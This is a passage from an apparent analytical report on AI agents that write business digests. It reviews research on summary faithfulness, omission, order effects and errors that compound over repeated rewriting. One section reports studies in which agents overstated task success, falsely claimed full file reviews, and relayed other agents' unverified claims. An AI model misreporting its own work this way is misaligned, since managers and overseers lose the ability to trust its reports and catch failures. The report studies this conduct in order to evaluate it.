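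Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to method. Their first argument is that fluent writing can hide thin content when judges only pick a favourite. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the difference, because their own win rates of 66% to 90% also come from overall rankings. However, their judges scored content separately before ranking, which may have made them pay more attention to it.

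They also object, with better evidence, to checking summaries against the source alone. When they ran this check with four automated methods, human summaries scored about six points higher than the models' on four of the five datasets. On the science papers the result reversed, with people scoring 68.9% and the models averaging 74.1%. People who explain research to the public often add background that is true but isn't in the paper, and a source-only check counts it as unsupported. Once the checkers could also search the web, the human scores recovered. In the terms used here, the writers had been less faithful and more accurate. An account manager who adds something remembered from a phone call to a report would lose points in the same way.

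Length may account for more of the disagreement. Human summaries of the science papers led the models' in faithfulness by 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 for the longest. The models' small advantage in coherence also disappeared on longer papers. The earlier studies used news stories, which are short and would have suited the models. A week of tickets, calls and notes from 400 customers is long, so the results for longer papers are probably more relevant to it.

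None of the five datasets contains internal business reports, and Liu and colleagues also left out summaries of conversations, which matter for digests of meetings and support tickets. The human writers also had advantages that few managers have. In one part of the study, 81 people wrote 120 new summaries that no model could have seen in training, with up to two hours for each, and the human lead in content grew. At two hours each, a head of customer success would need 60 hours to summarise thirty accounts. The writers also had no stake in the novels or laws they summarised, while an account manager has an incentive to make an account look healthy. The study therefore shows that careful people can still write more faithful summaries than the models of spring 2026, but not that a busy department head does so every week.

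The researchers call their results a snapshot, and stronger models have appeared since. Much of the evidence on those newer models concerns a different task, in which an agent reports on its own work.

### Agents that report on their own work

An agent that reports on its own work is both the writer and the subject, unlike one that writes about a customer, and its source is the log of what it did. Agents now do some of the work that digests cover. If an agent fixes software faults or reviews customer accounts during the week, its own report may be the only description of that work that reaches the Monday digest.

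The best evidence from real work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which compared the logs with 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers. In 162 of the reports (37.2%), at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond it, and 57 reports had three or more such claims.

Most reports had no errors. Yang and colleagues also tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and its published error rates imply that about a fifth of these claims were unfaithful. If those claims had been spread evenly, roughly three-quarters of the reports would have contained at least one. Because they were concentrated in a minority of reports, a manager who spot-checked a few could easily find nothing wrong and stop checking.

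The researchers also classified a separate collection of 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported something the agent had observed, such as a count, and 7.4% presented a guess about a cause as established. The collection contains only errors that users caught, so the true mix may differ.

Most of these agents had done real work. One added four items to a to-do list of six and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. Another released a software fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had tested the previous version. A third ran 225 tests successfully, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". A digest that listed these tasks as completed could have cited passing tests and genuine edits as evidence.

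Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a simpler failure, in which an agent doesn't read everything it was asked to read. They gave 12 models five reviewing tasks. One of these, turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, is close to writing a team digest. All the files fitted within each model's limits. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent.

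By that generous standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misled the reader. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, and within a model family, the more capable models were no less likely to mislead the reader.

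Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the faults the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that read every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their readers knew that some files still needed checking. At the example firm, an agent would be making the same false claim if it opened 250 of the 400 customer files and wrote "All accounts reviewed, no new risks."

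Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all agent work, because they designed the tasks to be demanding and refined them mainly against Claude Opus. They also didn't test people on the same tasks for comparison, and people skim long files too. The direction of the errors is easier to generalise, since it recurs in very different settings.

*AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on building or improving other agents. In nine final reports, the coding agents made claims that the logs didn't support, and in all nine they said the work was complete. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled robots and then judged whether they had finished the task. Across three configurations, they wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of failed attempts, or 27 of 99 in total.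 They failed to claim success in only six of the 126 successful attempts, and some of those six may have ended before the agent could report. These one-sided errors are some of the strongest evidence for the argument's second premise, at least for the part of a digest that covers agents' work.

One likely reason is that developers train agents partly by rewarding outputs that a grader scores highly. If the grader sees only the final report, a confident claim of success can score as high as actual success, and an honest admission of failure may score lower. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by its earlier model o3. Employees whose bosses read only their reports have a similar incentive to overstate success.

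Developers have made progress on some versions of the problem. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reviewed Anthropic's system card (its published safety report) for Claude Fable 5. It says Anthropic asked models to summarise coding sessions with failing tests and missing features, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the newer model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. It also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often goes along when its instructions call for a false claim that it judges to be low in harm. This matters for firms whose standing instructions ask for an upbeat digest.

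The figure of 4.6% is hard to reconcile with the file reviews, where Fable 5 explicitly claimed full coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. A failed test leaves an error message in the log for the summarising model to read, but a file the agent never opened leaves no message. Many of the failures that matter in a digest also leave no message, such as a customer nobody called or an account nobody checked.

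Handing the work to several agents doesn't solve this. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review, the agents read more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete still misled the reader, depending on the model. They also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. Suppose a support agent at the example firm reports that it resolved 40 tickets, but it closed 15 of them after only sending a reply, and those customers still have their problem. The Monday agent then writes "40 tickets resolved" in the digest. The report fully supports that claim, so the digest scores 100% for faithfulness.

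## Selective omission

A digest can mislead managers through what the agent left out, even if every claim in it is true and well supported. The agent has to leave most material out, because the example firm produces hundreds of tickets, emails and call notes a week and a page has room for perhaps twenty facts from them. A missing item counts as an omission only if it is in the record and would change a reader's answer to a question they need to settle.

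Whether a digest is wrong to leave something out depends on what the reader has to decide. Suppose a customer called Harlow asked about prices in three recorded calls in June, and the digest doesn't mention it. One manager decides which customers to visit before their contracts renew and would have visited Harlow, so for that manager this is an omission. Another manager decides how many support staff to hire and would have done nothing differently. If the same is true of the other ten readers, leaving the calls out was good editing for 11 of the digest's 12 readers.

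Readers rarely notice an omission because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. One way to expose an omission is to answer the reader's question from the source, then from the summary, and compare the answers. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with quarterly filings from large American companies. GPT-5.4-mini condensed management's discussion of the results to about 4% of its length, and two other models judged whether each version supported an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic view of the shares. The judgement changed for 31.5% of the filings when the models read the summary instead of the original, compared with 7.0% when they read the original again.

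The readers in this test were models, so the figures may not hold for people. A summary can also change a judgement by distorting what it keeps, so a changed judgement doesn't prove that something was missing. But Lee and colleagues added back the caveats and comparisons that GPT-5.4-mini had dropped from the summaries that changed a judgement. This restored the original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts.

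### Counting omissions

Some of the most direct counts of omissions come from hospitals. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays from the clinical notes. Their software picked out ten sentences per stay that seemed important and weren't covered by the summary. Two board-certified clinicians independently judged whether each was a meaningful omission. Both clinicians confirmed at least one in 24 of the 25 summaries. On average, both confirmed 2.8 omissions per summary, and at least one of them confirmed 5.6.

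The figure of 24 out of 25 is high partly because each summary gave the clinicians ten chances to agree. On average, they each accepted 42% of the candidates. Two people who accepted that share independently would agree on at least one candidate in about 86% of summaries, or 21 or 22 out of 25. The researchers also included no decoys, so they can't tell how often the clinicians would have accepted a false alarm. The clinicians did discriminate, though. They both confirmed 28.4% of the candidates chosen by the researchers' own software, but only 6.8% of those chosen by a rival method. Nobody searched the full notes for further omissions, so the true number could be higher.

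Lin and colleagues also cite Kahl and colleagues, whose clinicians found 46 omissions and only five invented statements in 147 AI-written chart summaries. The gap was smaller in another evaluation Lin and colleagues cite, where Christopher Williams and colleagues found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries and invented material in 42%.

Summarising hospital notes resembles writing a business digest. In both tasks, a general-purpose model condenses long, repetitive notes by many people for a reader who may act without opening them. But a hospital summary covers one patient, while the Monday digest covers 400 customers and has to leave out a much larger share. Doctors also share an idea of what a hospital summary is for, yet the two clinicians agreed on only 71 of the 141 omissions that at least one of them had confirmed. Twelve managers with different jobs would probably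 agree less. It is reasonable to expect omissions in most business digests, but not to assume the hospital rates apply.

Legal summaries have a similar weakness. *Gavel* (2026) checks them against 26 items, and models gave too little detail far more often than too much, with median rates of 76.5% and 26.5%. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date but at most 0.12 on each of the three settlement items. A filing date is a single value that is easy to find, while settlement terms can run to many details. A digest might likewise give a contract's renewal date correctly but leave out the concessions the customer negotiated.

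### The customers who go quiet

The harm an omission does depends on whether it fits a pattern. Over the next four months, 20 of the example firm's customers will leave. Twelve complain first. The other eight go quiet, logging in less and no longer answering emails. The record contains evidence of both, but the agent's digests list 90% of the customers who complained as likely to leave and only 10% of the quiet ones.

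Now suppose the agent named the same number of customers but missed the others at random, so that it named 58% of each group. The table compares the two cases using averages, so some customer counts are not whole numbers.

| | Complained first | Went quiet | Share who complained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 leavers | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Named, with random omission | 7.0 | 4.6 | 60% |
| Named, with selective omission | 10.8 | 0.8 | 93% |

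Whether summaries omit cases at random or selectively, managers hear about fewer than 12 of the 20 customers who left. Random omission leaves managers less informed, but what they do hear is representative. With selective omission, every sentence they read is true, yet they come to believe that customers complain before they leave, when two in five of those who left did not.

Among all the leavers, those who complained outnumber the quiet ones by 1.5 to 1. The agent is nine times as likely to name a customer who complained, so the ratio among the named customers is 9 × 1.5, or 13.5 to 1, which means 93% of them complained. A longer digest that named all 12 complainers and 11% of the quiet customers would produce the same 93%, because only the ratio between the two naming rates matters. Reading more digests doesn't help either. With random omission, a manager's estimate gets closer to the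 true 60% as cases accumulate, but with selective omission it settles at 93%, and the manager becomes more confident in it.

This affects where the firm directs its effort. Suppose that 60 customers complain during these months and 40 go quiet, and that a fifth of each group leaves, so silence is as strong a warning as a complaint. A manager who divided the number of leavers named in the digests by these totals would put the risk at 18% for customers who complain and 2% for those who go quiet, and would send the account managers to the first group. The monthly retention figures would show that more customers had left than the digests had named, but not that the extra ones had gone quiet beforehand.

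### The order of the material

An agent can select in this way without a motive. Even the order in which the model receives material can influence what it keeps.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older models (GPT-3.5-turbo, two small versions of Llama 3, and Phi-3-mini) summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast news interviews. The researchers split each source into three equal parts and measured how closely the summary resembled each part. In 5.94% of cases, the summary resembled the beginning more than the middle by a set margin. This measure doesn't show whether the model was wrong to favour the beginning, since people often put their main point first.

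Alessa and colleagues also had another model classify each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The classification changed in 21.86% of cases, though some of these changes may be errors by the classifying model. Complete reversals were rare. For every summarising model and both kinds of text, changes to neutral outnumbered changes from neutral, so summaries would more often make a delighted or angry customer sound indifferent than make an indifferent one sound delighted or angry. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that such changes affect readers' decisions.

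Newer models still show order effects, though not all show them strongly. For *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates. Another model then tried to reconstruct the content of each of the 1,242 speeches from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the end of the debate and omitted many speakers in the middle. GPT-5 showed by far the weakest effect.

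Parliament's speaking order changes from debate to debate, but a database query may return accounts in the same order every Monday. If that order is alphabetical and the model gives less coverage to the middle of the list, the summary will underrepresent Harlow and its neighbours every week. Shuffling the accounts before each run would make the omissions random. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the order effect in all five models by having each model summarise every speech separately, then group the points by type, before writing the final summary.

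### How much text an event leaves

A complaint may leave a ticket, an email thread and a recorded call. A customer who stops logging in only lowers a number in a usage table, and one who stops replying leaves nothing for a model to quote. An agent that works mainly from text will therefore find much more to report about the 12 customers who complained than about the eight who went quiet. A firm can partly correct this by tracking how often customers get in touch. Staircase's engagement score, for example, should fall when a customer stops doing so, and an agent can report the fall.

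The closest business evidence comes from customer calls. *Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025) compared 2,500 real contact-centre calls with summaries by 20 models. The researchers work for Observe.AI, a vendor in this field. The summaries gave too much space to negative sentiment and the early part of the call, and too little to the staff's efforts to build rapport. They kept only 54% of the kinds of identifying detail in a call, such as case numbers and product IDs. Models that condensed the calls more also tended to distort them more (correlation 0.72). On average, the summaries were about a twenty-fourth of the length of the calls, and a one-page digest of a week's calls would have to condense them far more.

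These measures treat a summary as biased whenever its proportions differ from those of the call. Under the definition used here, leaving out small talk usually isn't an omission, because no reader's decision depends on it. The tilt towards negative sentiment is more relevant. If models also favour negative material when they choose between customers, summaries will cover customers who complain at the expense of those who say nothing, but the researchers only studied selection within single calls. The older models that Alessa and colleagues tested tended towards neutrality instead, so the direction of the tilt probably varies with the model and the material.

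Lee and colleagues compared four models' summaries of the same documents and found that two models' summaries led to the same view of the shares only about 75% of the time. Some models made the outlook seem better than the source did, and others made it seem worse. Managers could therefore think their firm's outlook had improved when the firm had only switched models.

### Missing qualifiers

When an agent drops a qualifier or over-generalises, it can be omitting information as well as making an unfaithful claim, because it has left out part of a sentence. Changing the tense can have the same effect. Rewriting "Customers who tried the new dashboard in May used it every week" as "Customers who try the new dashboard use it every week" makes a finding about one month sound permanent.

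*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific papers. It counted conclusions without a stated quantity, past results put in the present tense, and findings turned into recommendations. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect.

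The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest service. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 55% of the AI summaries would have. This comparison included GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but none of the Claude models, which had generalised least. All ten models are now old. Also, a switch from past to present tense is often harmless.

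Lee and colleagues found a similar loss with newer models in a different experiment. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the company filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Earnings calls are shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may partly explain the lost qualifiers. The people who rate a model's answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which would teach the model to leave qualifiers out. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test this explanation.

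### Instructions and their authors

Telling the agent to be accurate and fair has worked badly as a remedy in the experiments so far. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and generalised less often. Cunningham and colleagues told their models to give equal attention to all speakers, and the order effect did not change significantly.

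Instructions that specify what to keep have done better. Lee and colleagues asked for the comparison, caveat or offsetting fact needed to interpret each point, and the share of filings with a changed judgement fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. For earnings calls, which had lost less context to begin with, it fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues wrote a prompt to counter the biases they had measured. It raised coverage in all nine models they tried, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, but made most of the summaries longer. An AI judge also rated the new summaries lower for quality, so a firm that relied on such a judge might have rejected the better prompt.

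Someone therefore has to know what the summary leaves out before they can write an instruction to include it. At the example firm, the head of customer success might tell the agent to "list customers who raised serious concerns this week". The request is sensible, but it excludes all eight quiet customers however good the model is. The person who writes the prompt may also have an interest in the result. A head of customer success whose bonus depends on having few accounts at risk has a reason to define risk narrowly. The agent will apply that definition every Monday, and the digest's other readers have probably never seen the prompt.

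### People who hold back bad news

Human reporting is selective too. In 1970 the psychologists Rosen and Tesser named the MUM effect, people's reluctance to pass on bad news to the person it concerns. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, participants in Rosen and Tesser's experiment had a message for a man to call home about either good or bad news. Nine participants told him everything at once when the news was good, and only two did when it was bad. Those with bad news were more likely to say only that he should call home.

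At work, the recipient may also control the messenger's pay and promotion. In a theoretical paper, Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley argue that subordinates who are reluctant to disagree with their supervisors stay silent or answer vaguely. They call this the "hierarchical mum effect" and argue that it affects what an organisation learns. *Can we talk?* (2021), a survey of employees at a large healthcare organisation, suggests that people hold back less when they have a good relationship with their manager and feel empowered.

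People may not withhold bad news mainly out of fear for themselves. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result and that the friend then asked about it. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average reluctance to share the result was 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted this reluctance far better than fear of blame did, and fear of making a bad impression was not a significant predictor. But a friend, unlike a manager, has no power over the messenger's pay, and people may not act as they imagine they would. Dibble notes that earlier experiments, which observed behaviour, had mostly pointed to self-interest.

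Replacing account managers with an agent may therefore change which news goes missing. Suppose the account managers, who would rather not discuss their troubled accounts, pass on 40% of the warnings from each group of leavers. The other managers then hear about eight of the 20, fewer than the digests named, but they learn correctly that 60% of leavers complain first. They know less about how many customers the firm is about to lose but more about how those customers behave before leaving, because the account managers leave out bad news selectively but don't favour one kind of warning over another.

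### A reporter with no career to protect

An agent doesn't risk a job or friendships by reporting bad news, so it might leave out less of it than an account manager would. Some evidence supports this. Dibble cites an experiment by Sussman and Sproull (1999) in which people who gave bad news by email reported it more completely and with less distortion, presumably because they felt less threatened. The models' summaries of the contact-centre calls overrepresented negative sentiment, the reverse of the MUM effect.

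But a language model learns from text written by people who soften bad news, and when users caught false claims in coding agents' reports, most of those claims overstated success. Even an agent with no reluctance to report bad news would still overlook the eight quiet customers, because they left so little text.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would give account managers and AI agents the same records, containing good and bad news of equal importance, length and position, and count how much of each appeared in their reports. They would vary whether the bad news reflected badly on the writer, and would include some that showed only as missing logins or unanswered emails. If agents reported more of the written bad news than people did but less of the bad news implied by missing activity, both sides of the argument would be partly right.

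Volunteers in an experiment have no careers at stake, so a firm's own history might be a better test. The firm could list the customers who left last year and run the agent on the record as it stood a month before each one gave notice, excluding later notes that would reveal the outcome. It could then compare the digests with what the account managers reported at the time. A gap as wide as 90% of complainers against 10% of quiet customers would be obvious with only 20 leavers. The firm would need nearly 400 leavers of each kind to reliably detect a gap of 60% against 50%. The example firm loses about 60 customers a year, so it would have to wait more than a decade or pool its records with other firms.

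## How errors carry over from one run to the next

An agent that overlooks Harlow one Monday may still notice the customer the following week if it goes back to the tickets, calls and usage figures. If it starts from last week's digest instead, Harlow is already missing from what it reads. The third premise requires errors to survive into later runs, and whether they do depends on what each run reads.

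### Four arrangements

Suppose a customer called Ashdown tells its account manager in May that it hopes to add 50 users in the autumn, if its budget allows. The account manager writes this down correctly, but that week's digest contains the sentence "Ashdown is adding 50 users." The firm could produce its later digests in four ways, and what happens to the error depends on which one it uses.

An agent that writes each digest from scratch uses only the records. Next Monday it rereads the account manager's note without seeing the wrong sentence from the previous digest. It might misread the note again, but the earlier error wouldn't be the cause.

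A chained digest draws partly on earlier digests or on notes the agent kept. The agent finds "Ashdown is adding 50 users" in them. Ashdown doesn't raise the subject again until September, so no new document contradicts the sentence and it can stay in the digest all summer.

In a roll-up, the agent condenses daily digests into a weekly one and weekly digests into a quarterly one. A mistake in Tuesday's digest can reach the weekly and quarterly digests that cover that day, but it goes no further unless the agent also uses one quarterly digest to write the next.

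The firm may also store its digests where later searches can find them, so an error could reappear in any task that uses those searches. For example, the May digest could go unread until October, when a manager asks an agent to forecast user numbers and the agent's search returns the digest but not the account manager's note.

| Arrangement | What the agent reads | How long an error can last |
|---|---|---|
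| Fresh digests | Records only | One run, unless its cause remains |
| Chained digests | Records and earlier digests or notes | Until some run removes it |
| Roll-ups | Digests of shorter periods | Up to the digest of the longest period |
| Stored, searchable digests | Whatever a search returns | As long as the old digest stays searchable |

Fresh digests can repeat an error every week without carrying it over from the previous digest. This happens when the cause of the error remains, as with the rule that counts members from contract dates. Once someone corrects the rule, the next fresh digest will be right, but an agent that writes chained digests may keep copying the old figure.

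Roll-ups can also lose information that each digest reasonably left out. If a customer's usage falls by 1% every working day, the change is too small to mention in any daily digest. Over the 65 working days of a quarter, usage falls by 48%. An agent that writes the quarterly digest from weekly digests, which were themselves written from daily ones, never receives the figures that would show the decline.

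Many agents can mix these arrangements, including the Notion and OpenAI agents described earlier. An agent might calculate revenue afresh from invoices but adapt its comments on each account from last week's digest. The reader would then see a fresh table above a chained paragraph, with nothing to show that they were produced differently. People work this way too when they write a monthly report by editing the previous one.

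### Two simple models

How much these differences matter depends on how often rewriting loses a fact and how often a later run corrects a mistake. Two small calculations with invented rates illustrate this.

Suppose a fact survives each rewrite with probability 0.95, and the agent can't recover it once it is gone. The chance that it remains after n rewrites is 0.95ⁿ, or 0.54 after 12 rewrites and 0.07 after 52. A summary rewritten weekly from the previous version would lose almost half its original facts within a quarter and nearly all of them within a year. Anyone who compared each summary with the previous one would still find that 95% of the facts had survived.

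Roll-ups involve fewer rewrites, but each rewrite removes more. If a fact has a 50% chance of surviving each of the three steps from the record to the daily, then weekly, then quarterly digest, it has a one-in-eight chance of reaching the quarterly digest.

The other calculation gives the number of false claims in each digest, assuming that each run adds e new errors and removes a share c of the existing ones. If the current digest contains S errors, the next will contain (1 − c)S + e. The total stops changing when the errors removed, cS, equal the errors added, so it settles at e/c. The table starts from an error-free digest and assumes 0.5 new errors a run, or one every two weeks in a weekly digest.

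| Share removed each run | Errors after 12 runs | Errors after 52 runs | Long-run level | Average life of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10 | 20 runs |
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 runs |
| 100% (fresh digests) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 run |

A firm that checked only the new sentences in each digest would find one error a fortnight in all three cases, even though one digest would contain ten errors and another two. The firm could halve the long-run number of errors either by halving the rate of new errors or by doubling the share of errors that each run removes.

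The argument about drift also needs qualifying, because in the model the total number of errors levels off if each run removes even a small share of them. If each run removes 5%, the total grows noticeably for about a year before levelling off. It grows without limit only if no run ever removes an old error, in which case it reaches 26 after 52 runs.

Both calculations assume that every fact or error has the same chance of surviving and that this chance never changes. Experiments suggest that neither assumption holds.

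### Passing a text along

The best-controlled experiment on chains of summaries used human summarisers. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, had crowd workers shorten 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in five steps, from about 2,000 characters to 64. They ran eight chains for each abstract, and after the first step each worker saw only the previous worker's summary. For comparison, they had workers condense the original abstract directly to each length. Because both kinds of summary were the same length, the difference between them shows how much was lost by passing the text along rather than by shortening it.

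The chains fell furthest behind direct summaries of the same length on the most important point, the study's conclusion, which they gave correctly about 25 percentage points less often. Minor details survived relatively well. At a length of 64 characters, facts about who had taken part made up 29% of the facts that the chains preserved in full, compared with 14% for the direct summaries.

One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. The last summary in one chain contradicted this finding. A business conclusion can depend on a similar qualification. If customers with discounts stay longer only because the sales team offers discounts to its largest accounts, a digest that omits this reason would support the wrong policy.

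As the texts got shorter, facts became less likely to survive the next step, while key words and numbers became more likely to. Workers who scored well on a quiz about the topic lost fewer facts than others when they summarised the original abstract, but not significantly fewer when they summarised someone else's summary. An experienced manager at the end of a chain may be similarly unable to restore what an earlier step removed.

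Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that chained summaries whose predecessor was the best of its group preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as direct summaries did. The exceptions were the conclusion and the main treatment. Chaining may have helped because a clear 500-character text is easier to condense than a technical abstract. Each step halved the text, so the experiment resembles a roll-up more than a weekly digest that stays the same length.

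Translation, unlike summarising, doesn't require shortening the text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had two small language models translate English passages of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. On news articles, one model lost factual accuracy about four and a half times as fast when the other language was Thai as when it was French.

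One of the Thai chains began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after being hit by a rock. The number 50,000 appeared in every version the researchers printed, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a compensation payment. Someone comparing only the amounts in the first and last versions would have noticed the change of currency but missed the change in meaning.

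A weekly digest would take almost two years to go through 100 rewrites, and new records would arrive throughout. The models are also old and small. Mohamed and colleagues could slow but not prevent the distortion by giving the models stricter instructions and making their word choice less random.

### Agents that rewrite their own notes

Much of the recent evidence comes from agents that keep written notes and update them as they work, which is close to how an agent writes a chained digest. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. The model wrote notes on how to solve the puzzles and repeatedly revised them. It had correct solutions available at every update, so errors in the notes can't be attributed to faulty evidence.

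The researchers chose 33 puzzles that the model could solve without notes. Its average success rate on them was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates to its notes and 38.5% after ten. Over ten attempts without notes, it solved all 33 puzzles at least once, but after ten rounds of updates it solved only 20. The choice of puzzles explains the perfect score, but it can't explain the fall in average success between the first round of updates and the tenth.

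Agents did worse on simulated household tasks when their notes were built up batch by batch than when the notes came from a single pass over the same material. Scores were 17 to 38 points lower with the batch-by-batch notes.

Zhang and colleagues then varied what the agent could see and do at each update, using the puzzles again.

| What the agent could do at each update | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
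| Rewrite its earlier notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

The researchers identify rewriting as the most damaging step. But among the agents that could only add notes, those that saw their earlier notes scored 20 points lower than those that didn't. A firm's digest is therefore not necessarily safe just because the agent writes every sentence anew. If the model can see last week's edition, that can influence how it reads this week's records.

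Digests mostly contain facts about particular customers rather than the kind of advice found in puzzle notes, so a small experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) is a closer comparison. Colaco and Lahjouji spread 12 facts through a long document and had a language model read it in pieces. In one version, the model repeatedly replaced its working notes with a new summary. In the other, the software kept every piece in an archive and searched it when asked a question.

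The model recalled about 95% of the facts with the archive, however often the software condensed its notes, but only 33% to 56% with overwriting, or roughly four to seven of the 12. Overwriting did worse because the model had to select what to keep before it received the question, whereas it searched the archive afterwards. A manager who asks in October about a customer's remark in May has the same problem with a digest.

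The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and ran on a single consumer graphics card, so its recall rates are weak evidence about current systems. Colaco and Lahjouji had also predicted that errors would grow faster than the number of rewrites. Recall was lowest with the most frequent rewriting, but the model lost roughly half its facts at every frequency, so the results don't clearly support the prediction.

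### Plans that become accomplished facts

As well as losing facts, notes can gain claims that nobody made. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) developed DerivAudit, a method for measuring these added claims. They took 400 unedited notes that language models had written about long conversations, and checked whether each note was supported by the conversation up to the point when it was written.

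A note passed only if the conversation supported everything in it, including the links between facts. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needed evidence of the move, the job and the connection between them. Two language models judged each part of a note independently, and a third judgement settled disagreements. On a sample, human reviewers agreed with the labels 96.0% of the time.

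The notes came with citations, but the cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the notes from one collection of conversations and 51.0% from the other. When Liu and Zhao added up to 12 other passages from earlier in the conversation, about 60% of these notes turned out to have support after all. Between 17% and 21% of all the notes still lacked it. These examples show the kinds of change they found:

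| In the conversation | In the note |
|---|---|
| Sharon hopes to set up a sports academy, and has a supportive social network | Sharon is building the academy with her network's support |
| The owner of a car has modified its engine and suspension and is learning about bodywork | The owner is transforming the car with all three kinds of modification |
| Tim is learning the violin and has played the piano for four months | Tim has been learning the violin for four months |
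| Calvin will continue working with Frank Ocean | Calvin is excited about a new collaboration with Frank Ocean |

Sharon's hope and the car owner's interest were both recorded as things they were already doing, just as Ashdown's hope became "is adding 50 users". In a firm, this kind of change would make sales forecasts too high and projects seem further along than they are. The note about Tim passed when the judges saw only its citations and failed when they saw more of the conversation, so citing a source doesn't guarantee that the source is enough to show whether a note is accurate.

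Liu and Zhao also followed notes through repeated rewriting. They counted how often the stated time of an event changed, and how often its status changed between planned, uncertain and real.

| | Gemma, first notes | Gemma, fourth round | Qwen, first notes | Qwen, fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing changed | 8.4% | 69.7% | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Status changed | 15.8% | 78.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

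If each rewrite altered 5% of the remaining correct notes, only about 19% would have changed after four rewrites. The observed rates are far higher, but they don't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the mix of notes and the models' settings also changed between rounds. The researchers present the rates only as a description of what happened. The data also come from benchmark conversations about people's lives, whereas business records often include dates and status fields that an agent could check before recording a plan as a fact.

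### Checking notes before storing them

Even if a second model checks each note before the agent stores it, most such errors may still get through. Liu and Zhao tested this kind of check with three mid-sized open models (Qwen, Gemma and Llama) on 391 notes they had already classified as supported or unsupported. Depending on the model and its instructions, the checker admitted between 59% and almost 90% of the 78 unsupported notes.

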